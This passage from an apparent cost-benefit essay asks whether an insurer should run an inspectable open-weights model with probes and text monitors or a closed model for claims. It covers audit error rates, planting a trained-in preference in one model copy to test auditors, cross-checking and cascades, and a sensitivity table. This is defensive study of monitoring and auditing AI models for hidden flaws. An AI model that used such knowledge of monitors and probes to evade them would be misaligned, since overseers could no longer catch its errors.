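False findings reduce the value of inspection further. If auditors wrongly rejected one clean model in twenty, and each rejection cost $50,000 in delay and repeated work, the expected cost would be almost $2,500. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that false findings also make a clean result less informative. If an audit flags 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, a clean result cuts the odds of a flaw to a ninth of what they were. If the audit flags 85% of sound models instead, the odds fall only to two thirds. An insurer could begin to estimate both rates for its own staff by training a preference into one copy of its model and mixing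 it with untouched copies, as suggested earlier.

The audit is worth nothing if the insurer would deploy the model whatever the auditors found, perhaps because it has already dismissed the clerks. Likewise, the insurer should count an explanation of the model's reasoning as a benefit only if clerks who see it work faster or correct more errors. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments, which found that adding an explanation to AI help did not significantly improve people's decisions.

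The insurer also has to subtract the cost of using the weaker model. With a text monitor on each model, the open one costs about $103,000 more per 100,000 claims, roughly nine times what the extra access is worth. The chance of a $10 million flaw would have to be about 4.6%, instead of 0.5%, for the audit alone to justify using the open model for 100,000 claims. A bank or hospital with more to lose from a hidden flaw could justify the open model at a much lower probability.

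### Using both models

The insurer could keep the closed model and use the open one as a check. Both would recommend a payment for each claim, and clerks would review the claims where the recommendations differed. If the open model repeats 30% of the closed model's errors, 300 failures get through, clerks review 1,900 claims, and the total cost with both models rented is $173,000. That is $47,000 less than the closed model with a text monitor, and it remains cheaper as long as the open model repeats fewer than about 40% of the errors. This design needs no probes, so a second closed model would work as well if it repeated equally few of the first one's errors.

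Different models can often be wrong on the same cases. In the cancer study described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that all nine models were wrong on 35.7% of the guideline decisions. If the models had erred independently, and each had been right only 15.8% of the time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was, all nine would have been wrong on 21%. Several scored much higher than that, so independence would predict an even lower figure. The insurer should therefore still send clerks a sample of the claims on which the models agree.

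Another design divides the work between the two models. *From Hype to ROI* lets a company choose a different model for each task and level of importance. Suppose the open model does worse only on the hardest fifth of claims, where it fails on 5.5% and the closed model fails on 3%, and both fail on 0.5% of the rest. The insurer could use the open model with a probe on routine claims and the closed model on hard ones, for a total cost between $207,000 and $239,000, depending on how much the detectors overlap. Using the open model for all claims would cost between $155,000 and $274,000. Dividing the work reduces the risk of a high cost, but it isn't reliably cheaper than the closed model, which would cost $219,900.

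Someone also has to decide which claims are hard. In a *cascade*, the first model answers when it is confident and passes other cases to a stronger model. The pair's errors are the first model's errors on the claims it keeps plus the second model's errors on the claims it receives. If the open model passed a random fifth of claims to the closed model, the pair would fail on 1.4% of all claims. If it passed exactly the hard fifth, the pair would fail on 1%, the same as the closed model alone.

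Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades on difficult mathematics questions. When speed did not matter and a mistake cost more than ten cents, the stronger model alone usually did better. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which was poor at the questions but good at judging whether its own answers were right. That cascade did better than the stronger model alone in most of the scenarios they tried, including some in which a mistake cost as much as $10,000. Open weights might help the insurer because it could use token probabilities or a probe to decide which claims to send to the stronger model.

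The insurer might also have the closed model extract facts from the file and an open model that it can inspect decide the payment. The errors of the two steps then add up, so if the first step goes wrong on 0.8% of claims and the second on 0.4%, about 1.2% will contain an error. A probe on the second model could not show that the first had left out a competing firm's estimate.

### Which inputs decide the result

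Zellinger and Thomson advise companies that are unsure of their costs to repeat the calculation over a range of values. The table does this for the open model with a text monitor and a probe, compared with the closed model with a text monitor. In the starting case, the probe catches half of what the text monitor misses, and the two options nearly tie, with the open model costing $2,700 more per 100,000 claims. Each row changes only one input from this starting case.

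| Input | Lower value | Open model's extra cost | Higher value | Open model's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text monitor's misses that the probe catches | 25% | $76,200 | 75% | −$70,800 |
| Open model's failure rate | 1.25% | −$24,200 | 2% | $56,600 |
| Loss per missed failure | $250 | $27,700 | $1,000 | −$47,300 |
| Share of one engineer's time | An eighth | −$13,800 | A half | $35,700 |
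| Cost of a review | $5 | −$5,200 | $20 | $18,400 |
| Probe's false-positive rate | 0.5% | −$2,200 | 2% | $12,500 |
| Closed model's price per claim | 1 cent | $3,700 | 4 cents | $700 |

The closed model's price hardly matters. Zellinger and Thomson similarly concluded that errors usually cost so much more than running a model that companies should choose the most powerful one available. Their exception was the cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, a weaker model that was good at detecting its own errors. A probe could give the insurer's open model a similar advantage, and the first row of the table shows how much that would matter.

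The insurer can use the same reasoning to decide which inputs to spend money on measuring. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes a measure of the maximum value of research on a single input. Here, learning how many extra failures the probe catches could reverse the decision, but learning the closed model's exact price would be worth nothing, because the closed model is the cheaper choice at every price in the range.

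That input is also the hardest to measure. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 test cases per model to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same method, the insurer would need about 6,100 claims per model to tell a 1.5% failure rate from 1%, though running both models on the same claims might reduce that. It would need more if many of the claims were alike. For example, it would need 11,600 if the claims came in groups of ten, each group from a single storm, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group.

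A trial of 6,100 claims would contain about 92 of the open model's failures, and the text monitor would miss about 37 of them. If the probe caught half of those 37, the true share of missed failures it catches could plausibly be anywhere between 34% and 66%. The break-even point of 51% is near the middle of that range, so the trial would not show whether the probe catches enough failures to make inspection worthwhile. To narrow the range to five percentage points on either side of the estimate, the insurer would need about 64,000 old claims for which it knows the correct payment.
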